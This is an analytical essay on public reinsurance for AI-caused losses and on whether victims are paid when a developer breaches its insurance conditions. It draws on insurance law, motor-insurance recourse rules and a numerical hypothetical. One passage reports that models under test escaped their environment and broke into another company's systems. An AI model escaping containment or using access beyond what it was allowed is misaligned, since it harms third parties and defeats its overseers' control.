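# Protecting victims when an AI developer breaches the conditions of public reinsurance

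## Public reinsurance for AI losses and how a breach could stop payment to victims

Public reinsurance is a state's promise to pay the part of a loss above what private insurers and the industry concerned have agreed to cover. Governments have made such promises for nuclear accidents and terrorism, where private insurers would not cover the largest losses alone. Since 2024, several authors have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). The state would provide this backing to companies that train the most advanced models (frontier models), and under some proposals it would ask them for safety measures or openness about risks in return.

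A condition of this kind is worth little unless a developer is penalised for breaching it. The obvious penalty is to refuse payment, but that would deprive the people the developer harmed, who had no part in the breach. If the state pays anyway, the developer keeps the benefit of reinsurance whose conditions it breached. Lawyers have faced this problem in motor insurance, banking and other fields, and have not settled on one answer.

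### Liability insurance, reinsurance and layers

A company that buys liability insurance (the policyholder) pays a premium, and if it later harms someone and owes damages, its insurer pays those damages up to the policy's limit. The injured person is a third party who did not sign the policy and has usually never seen it. The victim in the problem just described is a third party with a legal claim against an AI developer.

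A case from July 2026 shows how weak a victim's position can be. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Hugging Face had little leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power, but OpenAI had agreed to neither when the paper was written. OpenAI's business customers do have a contract, but it may not help them much because the standard terms cap OpenAI's liability at twelve months of fees.

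Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy. An insurer that has sold a policy with a $10 million limit might cover the first $2 million of any claim itself and pay a reinsurer to cover the next $8 million. Each slice is called a layer, and the layers together are called a tower. Under public reinsurance, the state covers the top of the tower. It seldom has to pay, but the sums are very large when it does.

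Liability alone does not deter a company enough once the possible damages exceed everything it owns. A firm with $10 billion of assets would lose the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in a $500 billion one. Such a firm is judgment-proof, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) argues that AI developers are judgment-proof to an extent. The paper therefore proposes requiring them to carry insurance and making them strictly liable for catastrophes, which means that a victim need not prove fault. But people take less care when someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers respond with inspections, premiums that rise with the risk, and conditions, which are duties of safety or disclosure that the policyholder must meet to keep its cover. A state that reinsures the top layer of losses has the same reason to impose conditions.

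### What developers can buy today

AI developers have little insurance compared with what they might owe. Specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own balance sheet. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times in October 2026, quotes the chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, who says the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and may be exaggerating, but the figures above support his claim.

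Developers also hold ordinary business policies, most of them written without AI in mind. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents falls under such "silent" cover, which neither mentions nor excludes AI. Insurers have started to add explicit exclusions. More than 60 insurance groups filed AI exclusions in 2026 with American state regulators, which had approved more than 80% of the requests by April, according to press reporting that CSIS cites.

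Insurers are reluctant partly because AI could cause many losses at once. They can normally promise far more than they hold because their customers' losses are mostly independent. AI losses are less so, since three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, as Trout and colleagues report. A defect in one model could reach thousands of businesses on the same day, turning what looked like many small risks into one enormous one. Insurers also cannot properly assess what they are insuring. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. The criteria it failed outright included the size of the largest possible loss and the gap between what the customer knows and what the insurer knows.

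Anthropic has told prospective investors much the same. It filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In a passage that the National Law Review quotes, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover harm on that scale. It adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. The warning alone is limited evidence, because companies going public list every risk their lawyers can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a finance professor to that effect. Still, a company does not lightly tell investors that it may face large uninsured losses, and this warning matches what insurers report.

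Abraham and Sharkey (2026), two leading scholars of insurance law, predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that concerns about the insurability of AI liability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already cover a good deal of AI liability implicitly. Insurers have begun to offer policies that cover AI expressly, and cyber insurance started in the same small way before it grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey also want courts and legislators to consider AI liability category by category. On this view, difficulty insuring one kind of harm is little evidence of difficulty insuring bodily injury or property damage, which insurers have long known how to handle.

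The optimists may well be right about most AI liability. Public reinsurance concerns the rest, and there the comparison with cyber insurance is weaker than it seems. The $16.6 billion covers a whole line of business, spread over many customers and many separate incidents, so it does not show that insurers could pay $30 billion for one developer after one event. CSIS argues instead that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists turned out to be right, because it would never pay. But a backstop that never pays can still change behaviour while it is in place, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that poorly designed backstops "create severe moral hazard".

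### Four proposals for a state backstop

No state appears to offer public reinsurance for AI yet, though the evidence is indirect. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a survey of AI insurance products as of May 2026, treats even discussion of a backstop like the American one for terrorism as a sign to watch for in later years. In the summer, CSIS was urging Congress to prepare a scheme, and in October some industry officials were still calling for one. This evidence is mostly American, so it could miss a small scheme elsewhere.

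China has come closest to public reinsurance for AI losses. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines calling for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI, with three regions as pilots. CSIS describes the system's purpose as speeding up adoption. The British and American terrorism schemes already cover some cyberattacks and might conceivably pay after an attack that used AI. But terrorism triggers their coverage, regardless of a developer's safety record.

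The proposed schemes differ in where a developer's conduct would matter. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a state programme in which conduct would affect the price developers pay. Developers above a certain scale of computing would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, the process in which a model learns from data. The programme is not strictly reinsurance, because the state would indemnify developers directly. Trout prefers this because an insurer in between would weaken the incentives.

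Setting the fee is the hard part because developers know more about their models than any agency does. Trout would survey a large panel of experts, including developers, on questions such as how likely a given disaster is within a given time from a model of a given size. Each respondent would also predict how the others will answer. Under a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents would earn more for answers that prove more common than the group had collectively predicted. If most of the others answer honestly, each respondent does best by answering honestly too. A developer still has a motive to understate its own risk, so the agency could exclude that developer's answer when setting its fee.

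To deter cheating by developers, Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and bar any developer from training a new frontier model unless it had taken part in the last survey. He does not say whether victims would receive anything if a developer cheated and a catastrophe followed. He does say that governments cannot credibly commit to withholding relief from victims after a major disaster, which matters for every scheme of this kind. If he is right, a well-advised developer will know that a threat to leave victims unpaid is partly a bluff.

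*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) emphasizes the conditions for admission to a three-tier insurance system. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. "Adaptive eligibility criteria" would turn safety practices into standards that developers must meet to be insurable. These criteria can keep a careless developer out or remove it at the next renewal. They do not by themselves settle who pays if a developer meets them when it applies, then drops its safeguards and causes a disaster before its next renewal.

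*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) comes from a coalition around the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Trout, now at AIUC, is again the lead author, with co-authors from insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, not all of whom endorse every claim. Trout and colleagues think private markets could cover catastrophes into the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain. For larger losses, they sketch a mutual insurer owned by developers, bonds that pass some of the risk to investors, special liability rules and a government backstop. In return for the backstop, the state might require security measures, transparency or premiums. In the private layers, the coalition wants claims handlers to pay valid losses promptly and enforce carve-outs, and wants insurers to encourage or require a structured incident report before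 settling a major claim. A developer with poor records could therefore have trouble getting a claim paid even when the loss is far too small to reach the government backstop.

The federal backstop in the CSIS paper carries no safety conditions for developers. Allen models it on the American nuclear scheme, in which operators share large losses among themselves before the government steps in. He wants Congress to prepare the backstop now and bring it into force in stages. He addresses safety in a separate recommendation that governments license independent bodies to verify AI systems. (Fathom, the organisation that developed this idea, sponsored the paper.) Some of the bills he discusses penalise bad conduct. An Ohio bill would give verified developers a presumption against liability, which a claimant could defeat by proving intentional misconduct or material misrepresentation. A draft federal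 bill would impose fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. None of these measures affects the backstop, and Allen does not discuss whether it would pay for a loss that followed a breach.

If a legislature enacted Trout's or Allen's scheme as it stands, whether victims were paid after a breach would therefore depend on the general law of insurance contracts, which was not made with victims in mind.

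### Four places where the payment can stop

When all goes well, the victim establishes her claim against the developer, the developer's insurer pays it, and the insurer then collects from its reinsurers. Separate contracts govern these payments, and the victim is not a party to any of them. A reinsurer normally owes money to the insurer, not the victim, so she cannot sue the state for its layer of reinsurance merely because the state promised to cover losses like hers. For payment to bypass the insurer, the reinsurance contract must contain a "cut-through" clause, as some do, or a statute must provide for it.

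A breach can interrupt this chain at four points.

The insurer may avoid the policy, which means treating it as though it had never existed, usually because the policyholder made a false or incomplete statement when taking it out. Suppose a developer falsely declared that it monitored its agents around the clock. In many legal systems, an insurer that relied on the declaration can return the premium and refuse to pay any claims, though some allow this only if the developer was dishonest or careless. Grounds for refusing to pay because of what the policyholder did or said are called policy defences. They have already come up in debates about AI. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety problem reported inside a company to deny cover to its directors, according to the Hindustan Times article. Sacks offered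 this as a way to help enforce a voluntary safety agreement, but it would also give people inside the company a reason not to report problems.

A policy might also remain in force but exclude any loss that occurs while a required safety system is off. Much then depends on the wording. One American insurer has proposed to bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant may lose its cover if the claimant merely mentions AI in her complaint. CSIS also reports that in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than twenty of Meta's insurers owed it no defence against thousands of claims about social media addiction. Even an insurer that loses such an argument can delay payment for years. After the drug company Merck suffered a cyberattack in 2017, its insurers invoked an exclusion for acts of war, and they did not settle until January 2024.

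With AI, a breach can also remove the evidence needed to resolve the dispute it causes. Discussing faults in the underlying model, Trout and colleagues point out that a carve-out is practically unenforceable unless someone kept logs from which to reconstruct the incident. A developer that switches off its monitoring may be switching off those logs as well.

The third break is between the state and the insurer. The policy is valid and covers the loss, but the state's contract with the insurer makes payment depend on the developer's compliance, and the state refuses to reimburse. Legally, this should not affect the victim, because an insurer that has promised $30 billion owes it whether or not its reinsurers pay. But the insurer sold that much cover only because the state promised to reimburse it, and without that money it cannot pay in full. The refusal also penalizes the insurer, which may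 have had no part in the breach.

The fourth break is the insurer's insolvency, which may happen because the state refused to pay or because one faulty model led to claims from a thousand customers at once. Any reinsurance money then normally goes into the insolvent insurer's estate, where victims may have to share it with the insurer's other creditors.

The order of these breaks matters because a reinsurer ordinarily owes the insurer only what the insurer itself had to pay. Even if the state waived every condition in its own contract and promised always to pay its layer, it would owe nothing if the private insurer below it had lawfully avoided the policy, because the insurer would owe nothing. A promise to protect victims therefore has to bind every party in the chain or bypass the chain. Trout's direct indemnity does bypass the insurer, an advantage he does not emphasise, but it is still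 owed to the developer, which is the party in breach.

### Developer A

We can use a hypothetical case to compare the answers in dollars. Developer A, which trains frontier models, has cover that requires it to monitor its AI agents continuously, but it has switched the monitoring off. One of its systems then causes $30 billion in losses to third parties, for which Developer A is liable. Nobody yet knows whether the monitoring would have prevented the losses.

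Developer A's insurer issued a single policy for the full $30 billion. It kept the first layer, reinsured the second with an industry pool and the third with the state, and has no capital to cover losses beyond the first layer.

| Developer A | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loss to third parties | $30 billion |
| First layer: private insurer | $0.5 billion |
| Second layer: industry pool (Developer A and four other developers) | $14.5 billion |
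| Third layer: the state | $15 billion |
| Assets Developer A has left to meet its debts | $9 billion |
| Bonds that rank equally with damages claims | $6 billion |

The proportions are invented but not outlandish. CSIS describes the coalition's sketch as roughly $500 million of private cover beneath an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The last two rows of the table matter as much as the layers because Developer A borrowed money before the disaster, and its bondholders rank equally in insolvency with the people it harmed. The two groups share whatever remains in proportion to what each is owed.

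Take the harshest outcome first. The insurer avoids the policy, and all three layers fall away. Developer A now owes $36 billion and has $9 billion, so each creditor receives 25 cents on the dollar. Victims get $7.5 billion and bondholders $1.5 billion, and $22.5 billion of harm stays with the victims. At the other extreme all three layers pay, and nobody asks Developer A for anything. The victims receive the full $30 billion. The bondholders get their $6 billion, and $3 billion is left over for the shareholders of a company that turned off its own safety system. (Both sums leave out legal costs, interest and fines.)

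Hardly anyone would defend the second outcome. Those who defend the first do so mainly because refusing cover might deter breaches, and they argue that a threat the state never carries out deters nobody. Under compulsory motor insurance in many countries, the insurer pays the victim first and then pursues the policyholder for the money, a right known as recourse. Some legal systems also let victims claim directly from the wrongdoer's insurer (direct action), which matters most when the wrongdoer is insolvent. A narrower rule would let a breach affect cover only if it caused the loss. Guarantee funds pay when no insurer is able or obliged to, but the industry usually finances them, so in this case four developers that did nothing wrong would pay.

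A regulator could also penalize a breach before any disaster occurs, excluding the developer from future coverage only as a last step. Outside the insurance scheme, the law could treat Developer A somewhat like a failing bank, keeping its essential services running while its shareholders take losses before the claimants do. California's wildfire fund combines several of these ideas.

Their disagreement depends at least as much on facts as on fairness. Recourse against Developer A is worth only what the company can pay, and its bondholders have claims on that money too. The threat of exclusion deters a developer only if the state could do without it, which is doubtful when three companies supply most of the market. Trout's point about governments and victims also raises the question of whether any state would keep refusing to pay once the victims were in the news. If it would not, it will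 eventually pay regardless of the contract, and the remaining question is from whom it can recover the money.

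## The case for refusing cover to a developer that breaks the conditions

The strictest answer is that the private insurer, the industry pool and the state should all refuse to pay, because Developer A obtained its cover by promising to monitor its agents and then broke that promise. On this view, a condition does not bind a developer that can break it without penalty. An insurer that must pay whatever its customer does can raise the premium next year, but until then it cannot insist on care. The other developers in the pool also have a grievance, because they pay to monitor their own agents and Developer A would gain an advantage over them if it got the same cover without that expense.

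Some supporters of using insurance to govern AI accept much of this reasoning. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, counts refusing claims among the tools insurers use to control risk, for instance when the policyholder was reckless. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that insurers with their own capital at stake will keep watching a developer and can require it to fix safety problems to keep its cover. But both also want victims compensated, so neither goes as far as the strict position.

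### How a breach defeats cover in commercial insurance

Commercial insurers commonly refuse to pay after a breach. English law is a useful example because Parliament kept some of the strict old rules in the Insurance Act 2015 and removed the rest.

Before buying a policy, a business must give the insurer a fair presentation of the risk. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a prudent insurer to ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision to take the risk, or the terms it would offer. The business cannot avoid this duty by keeping its senior managers ignorant. If a manager suspects that the monitoring has gaps and deliberately avoids asking, the law treats the manager as knowing about them. If the business breaches the duty, the insurer has a remedy only if it shows that it would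 otherwise have refused the policy or sold it on different terms.

These rules concern what the developer said when it applied. If Developer A was monitoring its agents at that point and stopped three months later, it may not have misrepresented anything. The insurer then needs a term that governs conduct during the policy. A common one is a condition precedent, which makes the insurer's duty to pay depend on the policyholder having done something, such as reporting an incident within a fixed time. Depending on the clause, a policyholder that breaks the condition may lose a single claim, or the insurer may be able to end the contract.

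Another is a warranty, which in insurance law is a promise that the policyholder must keep exactly. Under the old English rule, found in the Marine Insurance Act 1906 and in parallel case law for other kinds of insurance, the policyholder had to comply whether or not the promise mattered to the risk. A breach released the insurer from all liability from that moment, even if the policyholder later put things right. Insurers could also declare the application form to be the "basis of the contract". According to the official notes to the Insurance Act 2015, this turned every answer on the form into a warranty, so that even a trivial error released the insurer.

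Under the old rule, a developer that switched off its monitoring for an hour in January and then restored it would have had no cover for an unrelated disaster in June. It would also have had little insurance incentive to restore the monitoring, because its cover would have been lost either way unless the insurer chose to overlook the breach.

Section 10 of the 2015 Act replaced this release with a suspension. The insurer owes nothing for losses that occur while the policyholder is in breach, but cover resumes once the policyholder remedies the breach. A developer cannot get cover for a loss by restoring its monitoring just before the damage appears. If an agent plants malicious code while the monitoring is off and the code causes damage a week after the monitoring resumes, the insurer still owes nothing, because the loss is attributable to something that happened during the suspension.

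The reform therefore helps developers that correct a breach before a loss occurs, but Developer A's monitoring was still off at the time of its loss. An insurer relying on a warranty could refuse the whole claim unless Developer A showed under section 11 that the breach could not have increased the risk of that loss. Businesses and insurers may also agree on terms less favourable to the policyholder than section 10, provided they meet the Act's requirements for such terms, so a scheme could still write something close to the old rule into the policy.

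### A false statement about a security control

The closest parallel to a developer misdescribing its safeguards comes from cyber insurance. In April 2022, the American insurer Travelers issued a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The law firm Reed Smith (2022) puts the limit at $1 million. ICS had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, for systems including remote access, email and servers. In May, criminals attacked one of its servers with ransomware. Travelers investigated and, according to its complaint, found that ICS used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, arguing that it would not have issued the policy had it known this.

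Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) adds that hackers had used an administrator's username and password in a ransomware attack on ICS in December 2020. ICS disclosed that attack when it applied for cover and said it had since improved its security. Travelers therefore had a specific reason to check ICS's controls, but by its own account it learned the truth about them only after the next attack.

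The court never ruled on the dispute because in August the two sides agreed to rescind the policy from its beginning, with no cover for "any person or entity" for past, present or future claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). The case shows what an insurer can obtain by threatening rescission, but it is not a precedent for what a court would order. The reported loss was also ICS's own, so the company that allegedly made the false statement was the one that went unpaid. If a customer had also been harmed and had a claim against ICS, that wording would have removed the insurance behind the customer's claim too.

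A more recent Illinois case did involve liability to others, and the court ruled for the insurer. Call One, which faced a *qui tam* suit (one that a private person brings on the government's behalf), wanted its insurer Berkley to cover the settlement. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that Berkley did not cover it, and that the court let Berkley rescind the policy because of misstatements in a renewal application. The court rejected Call One's argument that Berkley had given up this defence by leaving it out of an earlier motion. A victim therefore cannot safely assume that the defences an insurer has already raised are the only ones it has.

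### Evidence that cover makes people less careful

The strict position depends on moral hazard, and the best-known evidence for it comes from motor insurance. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They used compulsory insurance laws, which states adopted at different times, to isolate drivers who bought insurance only because they had to. Comparing places with many and few uninsured drivers would not have been enough, because the danger of the roads may itself affect who buys insurance. They left out states and years with no-fault rules, which limit drivers' liability, and allowed for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year.

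Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each percentage-point drop in that share led to about 2% more traffic deaths. In a separate analysis, no-fault limits on liability raised deaths by about 6%. Cohen and Dehejia report the same effects in the abstract of their 2004 article. *On the Road Again*, another study of American states, covers 1982 to 2006 and finds higher death rates where states raised the minimum amount of cover. This suggests that the amount of cover matters, as well as whether drivers have any.

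The finding is less secure than those figures suggest. When Cohen and Dehejia directly measured the effect of compulsory insurance laws on deaths, the estimates were positive in some specifications and negative in others, and most were not statistically significant. They expected a small effect, because drivers who stay uninsured after a law passes have a new reason to avoid accidents. But their method infers the effect of insurance from the effect of the laws, so the unclear result for the laws weakens the finding. They also stress that insurance compensates victims who would otherwise get less or nothing, a benefit that death counts don't measure.

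Cover could make AI developers more careless than it makes drivers, because a careless driver may die in the crash, whereas a developer's systems may harm only strangers. The two studies support the view that cover can make people careless. But neither compares insurers that refuse to pay after a breach with insurers that pay anyway, so they don't show whether refusing claims makes people careful again.

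### Can insurers make developers careful?

Trout's article *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks when insurers' efforts to reduce harm outweigh the carelessness that their cover creates. He argues that much depends on how good companies' incentives were before they bought insurance. An insurer has room to improve safety only if companies were taking too little care, because insurance can only weaken care that was already at the right level. He thinks frontier AI developers take too little care because they are racing for market share, their competitors can use the safety research they pay for, and young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare disasters.

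Whether insurers then do the correcting depends on the kind of risk, customer, insurer and market. Trout expects the most from a specialised insurer that covers only catastrophes for a few developers, ideally one they own jointly. He would bar developers from meeting an insurance requirement through subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, since these are no real check on the parent. His favourite precedent is nuclear power. With very little data, insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

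Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from the record of cyber insurance that only regulation imposed in advance is likely to change much about how AI developers test and protect their models. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) explains that officials once hoped cyber insurers would discover which security measures worked and reward customers for adopting them. Instead, most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry and relied on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to enable it on some old accounts. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) adds that insurers avoid closer inspection for fear of losing customers to less demanding rivals. Insurers also often lack evidence about which measures work, partly because the lawyers they send in after an incident may not want a record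 of which safeguards failed.

If they are right, the strict position has a serious problem. A condition that nobody checks does little until a claim gives the insurer a reason to check, as happened with Travelers and ICS. The insurer may also have chosen the wrong condition, in which case a developer loses its cover for omitting a measure that would have protected nobody.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved, since they now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on a few controls to require. He adds that even crude premiums rise with the scale of a company's activity and so discourage some risk-taking. But an insurer that scans continuously could discover within days that Developer A had switched off its monitoring, and demand that the developer switch it back on. Such a demand would be effective partly because the insurer may refuse to pay later, as defenders of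 refusal will say. The insurer could also threaten to raise the premium or cancel the cover from next month, which would leave claims for past losses intact.

Weil relies on the insurer's own capital to keep it vigilant, but he concedes that this fails for extreme catastrophes. The cost would far exceed what the insurer could pay, so it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Developer A's insurer keeps only $0.5 billion of a $30 billion risk. Yet if that insurer avoids the policy, it also releases the pool and the state above it from paying.

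### Who bears the cost of refusing Developer A

When cover is refused at every layer, Developer A's victims recover 25% of their losses. Comparing this outcome with one where the insurers pay in full and recover nothing from Developer A shows where their $30 billion saving comes from.

| Recipient | All layers pay | All layers refuse | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | $30 billion | $7.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
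| Bondholders | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Shareholders | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion |

Victims bear three-quarters of the cost, and the shareholders of Developer A, which broke the condition, bear a tenth. Developer A is judgment-proof, so its shareholders would not lose more in a larger disaster. Refusing cover also cannot deter anything once the disaster has happened and the company is insolvent.

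Defenders reply that the threat has to work earlier, while Developer A is solvent and deciding whether to switch off its monitoring. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening in a given year with monitoring and a 2% chance without it. If the insurers pay regardless, the shareholders keep their $3 billion either way, and the company may as well save the cost of monitoring. If the insurers will refuse to pay after a breach, switching off monitoring gives the shareholders a 2% chance of losing $3 billion, an expected cost of $60 million a year. With no insurance at all, the same decision would raise their expected loss by only $30 million, from $30 million to $60 million. Cover that a developer can forfeit may therefore deter a breach better than no cover, which supports the strict position.

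The threat may also be larger than these figures. A developer whose insurers pay might go on to earn years of profits, which shareholders would also lose if cover were refused. Lenders who could lose $4.5 billion have a reason to demand proof of monitoring before they buy the bonds.

The deterrent is still much smaller than the harm. Switching off the monitoring adds $300 million a year to third parties' expected losses, yet if it saved Developer A $100 million, the company would still gain. The calculation also assumes that Developer A takes a 2% risk seriously, whereas Trout argues for insurance partly on the grounds that young companies do not. It further assumes that the state would carry out its threat after the disaster.

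The victims' $22.5 billion loss adds nothing to the deterrent. A bondholder can ask about monitoring or charge more for the risk, but a stranger harmed by the system can do neither. The prospect of its shareholders and lenders losing money might deter Developer A, but they could lose just as much if the insurers paid the victims in full and then claimed against the company.

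## Paying victims first and recovering from the policyholder, as in compulsory motor insurance

Compulsory motor insurance already works this way in Britain, the European Union and, for commercial lorries, the United States. If a driver lied on his application form or broke a term of his policy, the insurer may owe him nothing, but it must usually still pay a cyclist he hits. The insurer then claims the money back from the driver.

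All the policy's conditions apply between the insurer and the driver, but a statute overrides most of them between the insurer and the victim. Legislatures can justify this because they made the insurance compulsory largely to protect victims, who had no say in what the driver and the insurer agreed.

### Britain's Road Traffic Act, section by section

Anyone who uses a motor vehicle on a British road without insurance for harm to others commits an offence. The policy must cover death, injury and property damage that the vehicle causes on a road or in another public place, as the High Court explains in *RoadPeace v Secretary of State for Transport* (2017). The rules that follow protect victims only where the driver had a legal duty to insure, not where the insurance was voluntary.

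Section 148 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* lists eight matters that an insurer cannot use to restrict this compulsory cover. They include the driver's age and health, the condition of the vehicle, the number of passengers, the weight of the load, and the times and areas of use. If a policy covers a van only while its brakes are in good order, and the owner neglects them and hits a cyclist, the insurer must pay the cyclist's claim but may recover the money from the owner. The condition of the vehicle is the closest of the eight to Developer A's monitoring, because in both cases the policyholder failed to keep something dangerous in safe order.

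Policies also impose duties after an accident, such as reporting it promptly. A clause that ends cover if the driver fails to report has no effect on compulsory liabilities, but the policy can validly require the driver to repay the insurer. An AI statute could treat incident reports the same way, so that a developer that concealed an incident would have to repay its insurer while its victims kept their claims.

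A false statement when the driver applied for cover is more serious, because it may let the insurer avoid the whole policy. Under section 151 of the same Act, once a victim has a judgment against the driver, the insurer must still pay it, even if it could avoid or cancel the policy or has already done so. The insurer must also pay judgments against drivers the policy does not insure, including thieves. The main exception is for a passenger who knew or had reason to believe that the vehicle was stolen.

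Under the guarantee, the insurer must pay the full judgment with interest for death and injury, but no more than £1.2 million per accident for property damage. If an accident causes £2.4 million of property damage, the owners can expect about half their losses from the insurer under this rule and must seek the rest from the driver.

After paying the victim, the insurer can recover from an insured driver whatever it paid beyond what the policy required, which is the entire sum if the policy was void. If the policy did not insure the driver, the insurer can recover from him or from an insured person who "caused or permitted" him to use the vehicle. Someone who lends his car to an uninsured friend may therefore owe the insurer for the friend's accident.

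Until 2019, an insurer could ask a court under section 152, even after the accident, to declare that it was entitled to avoid the policy because of a false statement. With that declaration, it owed the victim nothing under section 151. Marson and Ferris (2024), in *The Motor Vehicles Insurance Directive and the Nullifying of an Insurance Policy*, trace the admission that this breached European law to the RoadPeace case. They report that regulations effectively ended the practice in 2019, too late for the victim in *Colley v Shuker*. An insurer can now rely only on a declaration it obtained before the accident.

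The change also gives insurers a reason to investigate earlier. An insurer that can avoid a policy after a loss can put off checking the application until someone claims. Travelers, by its own account, learned the truth about ICS's security only after an attack. If an insurer can avoid a policy only before a loss, it has to discover a customer's dishonesty by then.

Parliament's list of void restrictions has gaps. It does not mention the purpose of a journey, and many policies cover only "social, domestic and pleasure" use. If a driver with such a policy injures someone on a business trip, the victim may have to claim from the motor industry's guarantee fund instead. RoadPeace, a charity for road crash victims, challenged such limits in court. An AI statute with a similar list would encourage developers' insurers to use conditions that the list omits.

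### European law and the policyholder who is also a victim

EU directives set minimum standards for motor insurance in every member state. They expressly bar insurers from relying on certain exclusions against victims, such as those for unlicensed drivers and for vehicles that breach technical safety rules. The European courts have barred other exclusions too.

*Ruiz Bernáldez* (1996) concerned a Spanish rule that excused insurers from paying for property damage caused by drunk drivers. The Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice before it rules, argued that an insurer could owe the victim more than it owed the driver. He wrote that the motor insurance directives left states largely free to decide what happened between insurer and driver, so a state could deny a drunk driver cover or let the insurer recover the payment from him. The Court agreed that the insurer must pay the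 victim and may have a right to recover from the driver.

In *Fidelidade* (2017), the Court applied the same reasoning to false statements, in a case where the policyholder was not the person who usually drove. If false statements made a policy invalid, the insurer could not rely on that invalidity against an injured third party. National law still determined whether the policy was valid between insurer and policyholder, as long as that law did not undermine the victim's compensation.

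A harder case came seven years later, when the person who had lied to the insurer was also a victim of the crash. In *Mutuelle assurance des travailleurs mutualistes (Matmut) contre TN* (2024), a man identified as PQ had told the French insurer Matmut that he was the only driver of a car. The French courts found that the car belonged to TN, who usually drove it and had a conviction for drink-driving. A year after PQ bought the policy, TN crashed the car while drunk and injured PQ, who was in the passenger seat.

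Under French case law, an insurer that had paid compensation could recover all of it from a policyholder who had deliberately lied. France's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice whether Matmut could use the invalidity of the policy against PQ. The Court of Justice answered, and also considered whether Matmut could pay PQ and then demand the money back.

The Court ruled against Matmut on both points, with an exception for abuse of rights. PQ counted as a third-party victim because he was a passenger, even though he had bought the policy. Recovering everything from him would take away the compensation that the directive guaranteed. Abuse of rights requires both that the purpose of the rules has not been achieved and that the person artificially created the conditions for benefiting from them. The Court saw no sign of either, subject to the French court's findings. PQ was a genuine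 victim, and he seems to have lied to get TN's car insured at a lower premium.

In their commentary on the judgment, Marson and Ferris explain that full recovery would defeat the purpose of the directive, but conclude that an insurer may recover its payment if it proves intentional wrongdoing. The judgment does not support that conclusion, because PQ's lie was intentional and the Court still barred Matmut from recovering the full amount unless the French court found an abuse of rights. The Court objected specifically to recovery of the "totality" of the payment, so a state might still be able to allow partial recourse, but the Court gave no figure.

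The restriction applies only to money paid to the policyholder as a victim, so it does not stop an insurer from pursuing a dishonest policyholder for what the insurer paid to other people. A similar rule would not protect Developer A, which is not one of its own victims, but it could protect a business customer that was also a policyholder, gave false information about its safeguards, and was then harmed by the system it had insured.

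### Germany's caps on recourse

German law makes the same division through sections 115 to 117 of its Insurance Contract Act. Under section 115, a road accident victim can claim directly from the motor insurer, which is jointly liable with the driver. Under section 117, the insurer must still pay the victim even when a breach has released it from its duty to the policyholder, but only up to the legal minimum cover. Under section 116, if the insurer owed the policyholder nothing, the policyholder must bear the loss as between the two of them.

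This direct claim is available only when the insurance is compulsory. The Oberlandesgericht Bremen, a regional appeal court, rejected the argument that section 115 also applies to voluntary liability insurance. A German victim therefore could not bring a direct claim against the insurer of an AI developer that had insured itself by choice.

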